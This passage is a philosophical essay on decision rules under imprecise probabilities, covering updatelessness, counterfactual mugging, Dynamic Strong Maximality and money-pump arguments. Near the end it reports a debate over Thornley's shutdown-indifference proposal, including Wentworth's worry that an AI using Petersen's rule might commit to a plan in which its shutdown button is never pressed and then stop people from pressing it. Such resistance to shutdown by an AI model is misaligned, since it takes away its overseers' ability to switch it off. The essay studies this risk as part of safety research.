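In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, an agent might pay on tails with probability $t$. If Omega predicts by running one simulation of the agent, chance device included, and rewards the agent if the simulated copy pays, the randomised policy is worth $\$4{,}950\,t$. This is the average of the values of paying and refusing, weighted by $t$ and $1-t$, so the proof holds. If Omega instead rewards only agents that are certain to pay, an agent with $t = 1/2$ never gets the \$10,000 and loses \$25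 on average. The average of the two pure policies is \$2,475, so the reachable points no longer form a convex set.

The same can happen with D, E and F. Suppose a predictor reduces the value of every randomised policy to zero under both models. Unanimity then permits E again, because no available policy beats it in both models, but the better of D and F is still worth at least 2 under any weighting. A permissive agent may therefore pick E, which no updateless agent with an averaged prior would pick. This seriously limits the equivalence, since updateless theory was designed largely for problems with predictors.

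The other direction still holds. A policy with the highest value under some average of the models can't have a lower value than another policy in every model, because that part of the proof doesn't use mixtures. So whatever a predictor does, unanimity permits every choice that an updateless agent would make if its prior were an average of the models. An updateless agent whose prior is not an average of the models might choose something that unanimity forbids.

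### Does the rationalising prior have to be a reasonable belief?

People often appeal to complete class theorems to argue that an agent should have a single prior. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, reply that such theorems concern only behaviour. If no prior makes an agent's policy optimal, some other policy is certain to do better, but it doesn't follow that the agent should write down a prior and maximise expected utility under it. They add that the prior that makes sense of the agent's choices in hindsight may bear no relation to what it believes. An agent could instead use a set of models, rule out plans by Dynamic Strong Maximality, and choose among the rest on other grounds, such as the best worst case or a moral constraint.

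One reader answered that the rationalising prior should at least fall within the bounds of the agent's imprecise beliefs. The reader's example was someone who thinks we are clueless about the long-run effects of our acts and therefore works on animal welfare or cares for friends and family. That person's policy includes how they would react to every possible piece of news. They might change course completely on learning how shrimp are slaughtered, but not at all on learning something that seems highly relevant to the far future. The reader suspected that a prior would have to be oddly contorted to make that whole policy best for total welfare.

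The authors rejected the requirement. They took the set of models to contain the distributions that would be equally reasonable as beliefs, and they treated the rationalising prior as a mathematical device for describing behaviour. They saw no reason for the prior to belong to the set.

The reader then tried to derive the requirement from betting. Anyone might have to bet on any question, so a complete policy has to include odds for every bet. If those odds differed from the rationalising prior's, the policy would no longer be best under that prior. The reader argued that an agent may bet only at odds inside its set, so the prior must be inside the set too.

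The reply was that the last step holds only for a convex set. Suppose an agent's models give a proposition probabilities from 0.2 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 0.7, but nothing in between. Unanimity still permits the agent to bet at 0.5.

A standard bet bears this out. The agent reports a number $r$ and loses $(1-r)^2$ if the proposition is true and $r^2$ if it is false. Under a model with probability $p$, the expected loss is

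$$(r-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

so a report is better the closer it is to $p$. Raising the report above 0.5 makes it worse under all the models from 0.2 to 0.49, and lowering it makes it worse under all those from 0.51 to 0.7. No other report beats 0.5 in every model. Nor does randomising help, because picking between two reports at random has a higher expected loss than reporting their average. The agent may therefore report 0.5, the average of 0.4 and 0.6, although no model in its set has that probability.

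This reply depends on using unanimity as the rule. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane study a different rule, which permits an option only if it is best under some model in the set, whether or not the set is convex. Under that rule the agent is not permitted to report 0.5, because the best report under each model is that model's own probability. The reader's premise would then be right.

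An agent might leave the averages out because averaging models can destroy independence. Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss sets in which two events are independent under every distribution. Suppose one model gives each event a probability of 0.2, another gives each 0.8, and the events are independent in both. The probability that both events happen is then 0.04 in the first model and 0.64 in the second. In an even average of the two models, each event has a probability of 0.5, but the probability of both is 0.34, not the 0.25 that independence requires. Learning that one event happened would raise the probability of the other from 0.5 to 0.68. An agent that is sure the events are unrelated has a decent reason not to regard this average as a belief it could hold.

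However, it seems strange for an agent to be confident that no mixture of two models is reasonable if it can't say how far it trusts one over the other. The correlation in the average may just reflect uncertainty about which model is right, since one event happening is evidence for the second model. But accepting that explanation means accepting weights on the models, and an agent adopts a set of models because it doesn't want to assign weights.

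Who is right makes little difference to the choice of policy. If one policy beats another in every model, it also beats it under every average of the models, so adding the averages to the set changes no unanimous comparison. The theorem shows that the rationalising prior is one of these averages, but not that the agent has to believe it. A weaker form of the reader's challenge still holds. If the agent can randomise without penalty, a policy that is best under no average is worse than some alternative in every model, even if the prior is treated as a mere device.

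### Advice about a donation

The same reader used an example to show that unanimity over plans can forbid more than it seems to. In a week, a friend will donate \$1,000 to alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend). The friend will give \$2,000 instead if you call the research good, and nothing if you call it bad. You can look into the question first, with a 50% chance of finding a consideration slightly in favour of such donations and a 50% chance of finding one slightly against. Either would be far too weak to settle whether the donation does good or harm.

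For example, suppose \$1,000 for the research is worth 100 under Model 1 and −100 under Model 2. A favourable finding raises both values by 1, and an unfavourable one lowers them by 1.

| Plan | Value under Model 1 | Value under Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 100 | −100 |
| Always call it good | 200 | −200 |
| Always call it bad | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the finding | 101 | −99 |

After a favourable finding, calling the research good is worth 202 under Model 1 and −198 under Model 2, while silence is worth 101 and −99. The better choice depends on the model, as it also does after an unfavourable finding, so step-level unanimity permits silence in both cases. But as a whole plan, following the finding beats silence by 1 in both models. The friend still gives \$1,000 on average, and your advice shifts money from the case where the evidence was slightly bad to the case where it was slightly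 good.

As with Elga's bets, the problem is a combination of acts. Unanimity permits staying silent after a favourable finding if you would call the research bad after an unfavourable one. It also permits speaking up for the research after a favourable finding and staying silent after an unfavourable one, but it forbids staying silent after both.

By the theorem, no weighting of the models makes silence best. An updateless agent with a weight of 0.6 on Model 1 would always call the research good, whatever it found. Following the finding is best only if the weight lies between 0.495 and 0.505, where the donation's expected value is nearly zero. The authors make a similar point about the rationalising prior for work on shrimp welfare. Their reasonable models assign that work either a large positive or a large negative long-run value, and the rationalising prior weights the models so that these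 values nearly cancel.

The argument works only if the models agree on whether a finding raises or lowers the donation's value. If a "favourable" finding lowered that value by 1 under Model 2 instead of raising it, following the findings would be worth −101 under that model, and silence would be incomparable with following them. The reader accepted this limit. Someone who is clueless because they can't tell whether a consideration counts for or against an option can't adopt a policy of following the findings.

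The chances of each finding matter almost as much. If they were known but uneven, the friend could adjust the amounts to keep the average donation at \$1,000. If they differ between models, no single adjustment works for all the models. Suppose the chance of a favourable finding is 0.52 in Model 2. Following the findings then leads the friend to give \$1,040 on average in that model. The extra \$40 lowers the policy's value by 4, while matching the advice to the finding raises it by only 1. Following the findings therefore no longer beats silence in both models.

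The authors' main reply concerned side effects. They granted that doing the research and following it is better than doing the research and saying nothing. But both plans include the research, which takes time from other work and has other consequences. If these side effects are worth 5 under Model 1 and −5 under Model 2, researching and following the result is worth 106 under Model 1 and −104 under Model 2, and it is incomparable with doing no research and saying nothing. If the information arrives without research, giving advice still has side effects, because a friend who puts more money into a cause changes more than the amount of work done on it. The finding would have to be good news about all of those effects together, which the authors thought was an especially demanding requirement. The reader conceded that the side effects of research could change the result of the comparison.

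Another reader tried to remove them by supposing that looking up a new report takes five seconds and that any other effects cancel out. The authors accepted that following the report then beats silence, but they had meant their reply only for realistic cases. They also saw no contradiction in the example, since advice given without the report is still incomparable with silence. They seem right that the example doesn't refute incomparability. But it shows that being clueless about every act doesn't entitle an agent to adopt any plan it likes.

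### What is left to choose

If the agent can randomise without penalty, an updateless agent could have chosen any policy the permissive version allows by using some weighted average of the models. The permissive version therefore amounts to updateless policy selection without specifying the weights. The agent doesn't have to base its choice on a weight for which it has no evidence, but two agents with identical models can give the friend opposite advice, and nothing in their models shows which of them is mistaken.

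When unanimity doesn't settle the choice, the agent needs a second criterion, which can interact awkwardly with unanimity. In the discussion of the donation, the first reader imagined an agent whose second criterion ranks silence first, calling the research good second and following the findings last. Unanimity rules out silence because following the findings beats it. The agent then calls the research good, even though this is incomparable with silence under unanimity and ranks below it on the agent's own criterion. The availability of its lowest-ranked plan has therefore changed its choice between the other two. The authors replied that they had been thinking of cases where unanimity already permits everything the second criterion allows, and that outside those cases it wasn't obvious to them what to do. The default version, with silence as the default, would choose following the findings,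 the only plan in the table that both models prefer to silence.

Leaving the models' weights unspecified doesn't make the permissive version more cautious than updateless policy selection. Unanimity also permits a policy that binds the agent before decisive evidence arrives if that policy is best under some weighted average of the models.

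## Must an agent that requires unanimity keep to its earlier plan?

Suppose a permissive agent picks one of several incomparable policies and starts to carry it out. Partway through, it sees another course that is also permissible from there. Neither switching nor staying is better under every model. If the agent may switch freely, it can end up with something that is worse under every model than what it had at the start.

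The abstract of a forthcoming paper by Sami Petersen, on PhilPeople, describes the tension behind this question. Robert Aumann influentially denied that rationality requires an agent to be able to compare every pair of options. Most people who study the matter also accept that an agent's choices over time should fit together. These two views can conflict even in mundane problems where the agent's preferences never change.

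### A money pump for incomparable options

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept by not trading. In the first section's example, A and B are worth (4, 1) and (3, 3) under the two models. Suppose the agent can trade one for the other, and let A⁻ be A minus a small fee.

| Item | Value under Model 1 | Value under Model 2 |
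|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| A⁻ | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 3 | 3 |

The agent holds A, and a trader offers B in exchange. The models rank A and B differently, so an agent that applies the permissive version to single acts may accept. The trader then offers A⁻ for B. The models also rank these differently, so the agent may accept again. It now holds A⁻, although it could have kept A by refusing both trades.

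An agent with a single prior won't trade A for B and then B for A⁻. If it values B at least as highly as A, then it values B more highly than A⁻ and refuses the second trade. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that the permissive agent may also stop at B, so the trader can't count on a profit, but only luck protects the agent from making the second trade.

The default version, which takes whatever the agent currently holds as the default, refuses the first trade and is safe. But it would still refuse to give up A for B if the agent could then exchange B for A⁺, worth (4.1, 1.1), and so would miss an item that is better than A in both models.

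Looking ahead solves that problem, because A⁺ beats A when the agent compares whole plans, but it does not solve the original one. At the first offer, an agent that looks ahead rejects the plan of trading twice, which would leave it with A⁻, because keeping A is better in both models. It may still trade A for B. When it looks ahead again at the second offer, only B and A⁻ remain, and neither beats the other. The plan it rejected at the start is now permissible because A is no longer an option.

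### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's remedy is to let the agent remember that comparison. Dynamic Strong Maximality has two conditions. Write $\Pi_n$ for the plans open to the agent at choice $n$, and $V_p(\pi \mid n)$ for the value of plan $\pi$ under model $p$ once the agent has updated it on everything observed by then. The agent may follow $\pi$ at $n$ only if

- (a) no plan $\pi'$ in $\Pi_n$ has $V_p(\pi' \mid n) > V_p(\pi \mid n)$ for every $p$, and
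- (b) at no earlier choice $m$ did a plan $\pi'$ in $\Pi_m$ have $V_p(\pi' \mid m) > V_p(\pi \mid m)$ for every $p$.

At the second offer, the agent must keep B, because only that choice passes both conditions. Taking A⁻ passes (a), because B doesn't beat it, but fails (b), because at the first offer the plan of keeping A was better by 0.1 in both models.

Condition (b) has to cover plans the agent has since given up if it is to give Petersen's result that an agent in a fully known situation never ends up worse off than it began. Petersen's wording, that no other "such plan" was previously more choiceworthy, could be read as covering only plans that are still open. On that reading the last swap would be allowed, because A is no longer open and B was never more choiceworthy than A⁻.

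The word "strong" comes from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which proposes a rule for agents whose preferences may be neither complete nor transitive. The ordinary rule discards any option that is worse than another. Bradley's rule also discards any option the agent finds exactly as good as one already discarded. This addition makes no difference for unanimity over models. If X and Y have equal values in every model, and Z beats Y in every model, then Z also beats X in every model, so the ordinary rule has already discarded X.

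Petersen's rule treats Elga's two bets as it treats the money pump. Once the agent has refused Bet A, refusing Bet B would complete the plan of refusing both, which was worse than accepting both in every model, so the agent must accept Bet B.

### How tightly should the agent hold to its plan?

Decision theorists distinguish several ways of approaching a series of choices. Under naive choice, the agent picks an acceptable plan without asking whether it will later depart from it. Under sophisticated choice, the agent predicts what it will do later, takes those predictions as given, and works backwards to decide what to do now. Under resolute choice, the agent adopts a plan and carries it out even if it later prefers to deviate. In *Dynamic Decision Theory*, Steele calls the sophisticated approach orthodox and says the resolute approach treats the past as significant, as well as the future.

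The philosopher Edward McClennen introduced resolute choice in 1990. According to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), he thought of it as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. Sophisticated choice needs no cooperation, since each self does what it prefers, given what the later ones will do. The fundamental problem for resolute choice, according to the paper, is whether it is psychologically feasible. The paper suggests that cooperating selves might rule out certain decisions in advance, or might obey their predecessors' recommendations, possibly within limits.

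These limits distinguish Petersen's rule from resolute choice. An agent that uses step-level unanimity gives no weight to its earlier plans. An agent that combines Petersen's rule with naive choice consults the past only to choose among acts that its present preferences permit. A resolute agent follows its plan even if every updated model favours something else.

| Attachment to the earlier plan | Having swapped A for B, may it take A⁻? | Having refused Elga's Bet A, may it refuse Bet B? | After tails, does it pay Omega? |
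|---|---|---|---|
| None (step-level unanimity) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The past decides only among acts permitted now (Petersen's rule with naive choice) | No | No | No |
| The plan overrides present preference (resolute choice) | No | No | Yes, if it had planned to |

The middle row does not always require the agent to keep to its earlier plan. Suppose the second trade also offers D, worth (2, 3.5), which is incomparable with both A and B. An agent that set off for B may take D instead, because no plan was ever better than D. Gustafsson describes a slightly stricter policy, the Conservative Approach, under which the agent follows its adopted plan unless it prefers not to. That agent would have to keep B. Petersen's rule excludes bad combinations of choices without holding the agent to the plan it had in mind.

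In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent has only one option left. After tails, every updated model ranks refusing above paying the \$100, so paying fails condition (a), whatever the agent thought before the toss. Petersen counts it as a merit of the rule that it never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, which an agent must do to pay Omega.

Petersen remarks that people in AI alignment often discuss an informal version of resolute choice under the name "updatelessness". The two do recommend the same conduct to an agent that considered Omega's offer before the toss and planned to pay. But in Nesov's story the agent hears of the offer only after the coin has landed, so it never adopted a plan that it could now carry out. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it acts on the policy it would have chosen from its prior, whether or not it ever chose one. A merely resolute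 agent has no reason to pay unless it had earlier resolved to act in that way too. (One of Petersen's readers also objected that choosing against present preference is David Gauthier's version of resoluteness and not McClennen's.)

### When probabilities depend on the plan

Petersen states in Proposition 3 that naive choice with Dynamic Strong Maximality is consistent under uncertainty. A plan that is permissible before an observation remains permissible afterwards, and the agent never comes to accept a plan that it would have rejected earlier. Petersen assumes, among other things, that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it (plan-independent probabilities).

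Counterfactual mugging violates this assumption, even though the agent's plans don't affect how the coin lands. We can treat the toss as having three possible results: heads and Omega pays, heads and Omega doesn't pay, and tails. Their probabilities are $h$, 0 and $1-h$ if the agent's policy is to pay after tails, and 0, $h$ and $1-h$ if its policy is to refuse. The probability of the first result therefore depends on what the agent plans to do after the toss.

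Without the assumption, there may be no option that meets both conditions. After tails, paying fails (a), because refusing is now better in every model. Refusing fails (b), because before the toss the policy of paying was better in every model. If both conditions are strict requirements, neither option is permitted. Petersen describes (b) as a partial tie-breaker, which suggests that it should lapse when it would rule out everything that (a) permits, so the agent would refuse.

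Petersen's proofs assume a single probability distribution, and the incompleteness comes from the agent's values. Under ex ante unanimity, the values are agreed and the incompleteness comes from having several probability distributions. This difference matters little when probabilities don't depend on the plan, because Faro and Lefort's calculation treats each model separately. It divides each model's comparison by the probability of the observed event, so it holds for any number of models.

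Proposition 6 drops plan-independence, and Petersen says it covers problems with predictors. It replaces naive choice with sophisticated choice but still assumes Preference Stability, which requires the agent's ranking of plans to stay the same from one choice to another. Whether this assumption holds depends on what the agent ranks. If it ranks whole policies, the assumption is false in counterfactual mugging, because the agent ranks paying highest before the toss and refusing highest after tails.

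Suppose instead that the agent ranks only what remains of each plan after the coin lands tails, which is either paying or refusing. Then the assumption holds, because before the toss the agent would already have agreed that it is \$100 better off refusing once it has seen tails. A sophisticated agent can foresee that it won't pay, so it excludes paying from the plans it could carry out and expects to refuse from the beginning. It never disagrees with itself, but with a fair coin it gives up an expected \$4,950.

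Petersen's own example is Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus's sequential form of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In the usual transparent version, the predictor fills the boxes as before, but the agent can see into both before it chooses. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take both boxes if it found them full. The predictor foresees this too, so the agent gets \$1,000. Petersen is right that incomparable options don't make the result worse here, since an agent with complete preferences that reasoned in this way would do no better. But the proposition guarantees only that the agent gets the best of the plans it would carry out, and a predictor may reward a plan that the agent wouldn't carry out.

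### What the agent has to remember

Clifton and DiGiovanni's essay gives Dynamic Strong Maximality as an example of a rule that avoids sure losses without a single prior. A reader asked whether an agent could use it while replanning at every step. Such an agent would list the undominated plans, pick one by some further criterion, take that plan's first act, and then start over. The reader wanted to know whether the agent would have to commit to a plan or would avoid dominated sequences automatically.

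The respondent said that the agent need never take an act that it now considers worse than an alternative. In general, though, it must also rule out any plan that looks acceptable now but was dominated from its earlier standpoint. The reader concluded that the procedure as first described would probably be dynamically inconsistent and needed this extra step. The respondent agreed, but said the step matters only to someone who accepts norms linking choices at different times.

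The extra step amounts to condition (b). An agent that recomputes using (a) alone can be money-pumped. An agent that also applies (b) can recompute as often as it likes without being money-pumped, but it needs a good memory.

In the donation example from the last section, unanimity permits silence after one finding if the agent would speak in line with the evidence after the other, but it forbids silence after both. An agent that chooses its plan only after seeing the finding can tell itself, whichever finding it sees, that it would have spoken after the other. It will then be silent in both cases. Nobody watching a single case would notice, because silence after either finding fits some permissible plan.

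To exclude this, the agent must apply condition (b) to its whole earlier plan, including the instructions for findings that never came. After good news, it may fall silent if it had planned to condemn the research after bad news, but not if it had planned to stay silent after bad news. Its options now depend on what it would have done in a situation that didn't arise. This idea is familiar in updateless theory, but it is a little surprising here because no predictor is involved. Clifton and DiGiovanni's side of the exchange acknowledged the computational demands but treated them as separate from the question of what an ideal agent should do.

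### Why should an old plan matter?

Elga thinks that having refused an earlier bet shouldn't matter, at least to someone who cares only about money. Sud sets out the argument using an agent named Sally, who faces Bet B with the same probabilities and payoffs whether she has just refused Bet A or was never offered it. If having refused Bet A changes how she treats Bet B, she seems to be reasoning like someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket.

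The reply that Sally could care about not completing a foolish sequence changes the case, since Elga stipulated that she cares only about money. Many people may still care about this, however. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* argues that social creatures can't help caring about the stories others could tell about their conduct over time. For someone with that concern, keeping to a plan can be the best way to get what they want now.

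A better answer for Sally is that Petersen's rule doesn't make Bet B worth any more to her. Her models disagree about Bet B in both scenarios, so as far as money is concerned, she may accept or refuse it. She could decide by tossing a coin or by looking at what she did earlier. If she goes by what she did earlier, she never acts against her own preferences, and she can't end up with nothing where she could have had a sure \$5.

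This shows only that Sally may use the rule, not that she must. Before the first bet, she has a good reason to want the rule to govern her, because on every model a disposition to refuse both bets leaves her \$5 worse off than accepting both. Once she has refused Bet A, the \$5 is gone and can't be her reason for accepting Bet B, so Elga seems right about that moment.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele take the key issue to be whether an agent with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They argue, against Elga, that she can.

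A more sweeping objection denies that a person's earlier plans have any special authority over them. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that when we judge rationality, two stages of one person's life are related in much the same way as two different people. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, quotes the view's two claims, that all requirements of rationality concern a single time and that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, you should treat yesterday's plan like advice from another person who knew less than you do now.

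In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to explain a long-standing scepticism about updateless decision theory and about consistency over time as a requirement of rationality. In a joint essay, DiGiovanni and Clifton add that an earlier self who can bind a later one should still do so when it is beneficial. The later self then makes no real decision, so nobody can accuse it of choosing badly. On Hedden's view, it is therefore still sensible to sign Nesov's contract, under which refusing to pay Omega would cost \$1,000, but not to pay Omega without a contract.

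Hedden accepts that this objection conflicts with conditionalization, the principle that your present probabilities should fit your old ones in light of what you have learned. So someone who rejects old plans on Hedden's grounds can't insist that an agent get its present models by updating the ones it held yesterday. Step-level unanimity would have to start from whatever set of models the agent's present evidence supports.

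Several philosophers have defended norms that span time. *A Reply to the Synchronist* argues that such norms govern processes, such as reasoning, that do not exist at an instant. Hedden later allowed that there might be requirements on reasoning, provided they derive from more basic requirements on what one believes at each time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one norm that spans time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Real agents need something like this norm because nobody specifies an act for every possible observation.

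Hedden's view allows Petersen's rule, because if several acts are permissible now, the present self may pick the one that fits an earlier plan. Resolute choice is harder to reconcile with Hedden's view, because it requires the present self to do something it considers inferior.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson wants to show that incomparability is irrational, and so needs a money pump that the agent can't escape by luck. Gustafsson assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the problem the agent can still reach. On this assumption, an agent that has swapped A for B does nothing wrong by then taking A⁻. But an agent that makes both swaps has clearly gone wrong somewhere, so the mistake must be the first swap. Gustafsson infers that the agent should keep A, whatever it would have done after swapping.

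That precaution stops the simple pump but exposes the agent to a longer one. Let A⁻⁻ be A minus two fees, worth (3.8, 0.8), and B⁻ be B minus one fee, worth (2.9, 2.9). The agent holds A and knows in advance that it will face these offers.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with A⁻ | Goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | Ends with A⁻⁻ | Goes to offer 3 |
| 3 | Ends with B | Goes to offer 4 |
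| 4 | Ends with B⁻ | Keeps A |

The agent reasons backwards. At offer 4 it might take B⁻ or keep A, since they are incomparable. At offer 3 it should therefore take B, because declining risks B⁻ and can't lead to anything better than B on both models. Offer 2 is then a choice between A⁻⁻ and B, which are incomparable, so it might take either. At offer 1, declining risks A⁻⁻ and can't lead to anything better than A⁻ on both models. The agent is therefore required to accept A⁻ at once, although it could have kept A by declining every offer, and the trader no longer depends on luck.

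An agent that uses Petersen's rule with naive choice ends with A or B, not a worse version of either. At offer 1, the plan of declining everything beats A⁻ in both models, so the agent declines. It can't take A⁻⁻ at offer 2 for the same reason. If it reaches offer 4, it can't take B⁻, because B was available one step earlier.

Gustafsson's objection is aimed at the Conservative Approach but applies equally to Petersen's rule. The agent's only reason to avoid B⁻ was that it could have had B, and by offer 4 it no longer can, so that reason is gone. Elga makes the same argument about Sally, and the cases against Petersen's rule and for completeness both rest on it. Anyone who accepts Separability has to reject the rule, but without Separability the longer pump is no objection to it.

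The precaution seems to be the weakest step. Suppose the agent is certain at offer 3 that it would keep A at offer 4, perhaps because it always breaks ties that way. It then faces a choice between B and A, which are incomparable, and has nothing to guard against. Gustafsson still requires it to take B, arguing that what is rational now can't depend on what the agent will actually do later. But it can surely depend on what the agent now expects to do later, as Gustafsson grants elsewhere. Gustafsson admits that the result may look puzzling and attributes this to a doubt about Separability.

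Gustafsson's case against full resolute choice is stronger. If an agent's preferences already reflect everything it cares about, following a plan against them means doing what it thinks is worse, all things considered. A defender can say that following the plan is still better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason at the time of planning, but the agent's alternative now is to deviate, which it prefers.

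Some defenders say instead that adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, or removes its ability to deviate. Gustafsson replies that an agent that has to change its preferences to avoid exploitation has conceded that something was wrong with them. Removing the ability to deviate is an extra option at the start, and one can describe a problem in which that option is missing or costs too much. The same reply applies to counterfactual mugging, because an agent that could have bound itself before the toss faces an easier problem than Nesov's. Updateless theorists have to defend paying without such a device, so they must reject the premise that an agent should always do what it now prefers.

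### Does the rule complete the agent's preferences at the start?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Petersen's rule preserves incomplete preferences in name only. As Wentworth understood it, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start, then acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Critics had expected the agent's preferences to become complete gradually, but on his reading this would happen all at once.

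The dispute arose from Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people switch them off. Such a system would have no preference between outcomes in which someone presses its shutdown button at different times, so that it wouldn't spend resources to influence the button. Wentworth feared that a system using Petersen's rule might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then prevent anyone from pressing it. Petersen agreed that the rule alone wouldn't make a system safe to switch off and said that other parts of Thornley's proposal had to do that.

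On the main charge, Petersen distinguished what an agent may choose from what it happens to choose. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards either. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay all along. Preferences become more complete, in Petersen's sense, only if repeated choices shrink the set of permissible options.

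Suppose that an agent chooses between A and B twice and keeps both items, whose values add up. Under its two models, taking A twice is worth (8, 2), taking one of each is worth (7, 4), and taking B twice is worth (6, 6). None of these outcomes is better than another under both models, so taking A first doesn't commit the agent to either item in the second choice.

In a slight variation based on an example of Petersen's, the agent first chooses between A and B⁺, and then between A⁺ and B. Each plus adds 0.1 under both models.

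| First item, second item | Value under Model 1 | Value under Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A⁺ | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| A, B | 7 | 4 |
| B⁺, A⁺ | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| B⁺, B | 6.1 | 6.1 |

Taking B⁺ and then A⁺ is better than taking A and then B. An agent that takes A first must therefore take A⁺ second, although A⁺ and B are incomparable on their own. Petersen can say that the set of permissible plans has not shrunk, because A followed by B was never permissible. Wentworth can say that the agent now behaves exactly like one that prefers A⁺ to B. Both are right, but Wentworth's description is the useful one for predicting what the agent will do next.

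Petersen uses the example to show that the agent can't be described as indifferent between A and B⁺. An agent indifferent between them would prefer A to B, and therefore A⁺ to B, so it would never end up with B⁺ and B, a result the rule permits. This rules out one complete ranking, but each permissible result fits some other complete ranking. An updateless agent would choose A and A⁺ if its weight on Model 1 were above 0.7, B⁺ and B if it were below about 0.63, and B⁺ and A⁺ if it were in between.

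The difference should show up if the agent faces the same pair of choices again the next day. An updateless agent whose weight is fixed and not at one of those thresholds will repeat its choices, while an agent using Petersen's rule could apparently take A and A⁺ one day and B⁺ and B the next. But if the agent using Petersen's rule foresees both days, they form a single problem, and the rule forbids that combination because it is worth (14.2, 8.2), while taking B⁺ and A⁺ on both days is worth (14.4, 8.4). The more future choices an agent foresees, the more its early choices can restrict its later ones. Petersen has separate results for choices that the agent never foresaw.

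## Does either rule commit before decisive information arrives?

An agent that ranks policies in advance need not commit early, because the policies it ranks may include waiting for evidence and acting on it. Neither rule gives the agent a reason to bind itself early unless waiting has a drawback, as it often does in dealings with other people. In those cases, both rules may require the agent to commit before the evidence arrives.

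### When looking first does harm

In an ordinary decision, free information can't lower the value of the best policy, because the agent can ignore what it observes and act as it would have without looking. This holds under each model, so an agent with many models also loses no options by looking.

In games where moving first is an advantage, however, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player, as *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) notes. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can't judge when to swerve, so the other driver, who would rather lose than crash, gives way. Bostrom uses the term "commitment hazard" for the risk that a piece of information will weaken one's ability to commit credibly.

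The damage often comes from others knowing that a player is informed. Hailin Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* (2015), describes a game in which a player expects to earn 2 if she doesn't know the state of the world, 1 if she knows it and her opponent is aware that she does, and 3 if she knows it but her opponent wrongly thinks she doesn't. Neyman, in *The Positive Value of Information* (1991), objects that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games. If both are part of one larger game, gaining information can't leave a player worse off at equilibrium as long as nobody else's information changes.

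Liu also considers a player who has a set of probabilities and chooses the act with the best worst case. More information can hurt this player even when the opponent doesn't know the player has it. Learning a fact can widen the range of probabilities for some event, an effect called dilation, and a wider range makes the worst case look worse. A player who chose a policy in advance and kept to it would avoid this loss, because they wouldn't apply the worst-case rule again after learning the fact.

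### Which facts may a policy depend on?

In the post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), the AI alignment researcher Martín Soto argues that an updateless agent must decide in advance which information its actions may depend on, and that it can base this decision only on an untested prior. Soto was arguing against the hope that very capable AI systems would avoid conflict with one another simply by being updateless.

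Soto first replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit has the same reason to adopt the policy of paying as it had before the coin toss. If it works out the digit and lets its choice depend on the answer, it will refuse to pay whenever the digit goes against it, and so lose the advantage of being an agent that pays. Yet knowing the digit might be useful elsewhere, such as on a quiz show that asks about it. If the agent foresaw the quiz show, it could plan to compute the digit, use it there and then forget it. But an agent usually can't list every situation it will face, so it has to guess, for each fact, whether responding to it will do more good than harm.

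In a companion post, *The lattice of partial updatelessness*, Soto matches each commitment to the set of facts that the agent will ignore. The number of possible commitments therefore doubles with each additional fact, from $2^3 = 8$ with three facts to more than a million with twenty. An agent that ignores every fact is completely updateless, and one that ignores none updates in the ordinary way. Many commitments between these extremes can't be ranked. For example, an agent that ignores only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the second.

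In Chicken, an agent that drives straight only if the other driver seems ready to swerve can be exploited. If the other driver learns of this policy, they will drive straight even if they had been inclined to swerve, because they know they will win. An agent that drives straight whatever it sees may frighten them into swerving. Soto adds that the same problem can arise even if the agent can't see the other driver. If it thinks hard about what they will do, it may act on its conclusion, and an opponent who anticipates this can exploit it. The agent may therefore see a reason to commit before it has thought much. *The Commitment Races problem* likewise describes strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible.

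Soto argues that an agent doesn't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is still deciding from its prior.

Having more models doesn't remove this trade-off either. The best policy may ignore different facts under each model, and the agent then relies on several untested priors instead of one.

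An earlier attempt to build such an agent met this difficulty. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes an agent that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly, chooses a policy using those early probabilities, then runs the inductor for longer and feeds the later results into the policy. If the full run takes $n$ steps, the agent might choose its policy after about $\log n$ steps.

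In counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin, this agent pays as long as the early run is too short to compute how the coin lands. If the agent chooses its policy earlier, it will also pay when the coin is easier to compute, but its beliefs will be cruder when it chooses. It needs to choose after its beliefs are sensible but before the critical information arrives. Demski offered no principled way to find that moment and called the method "a dirty trick".

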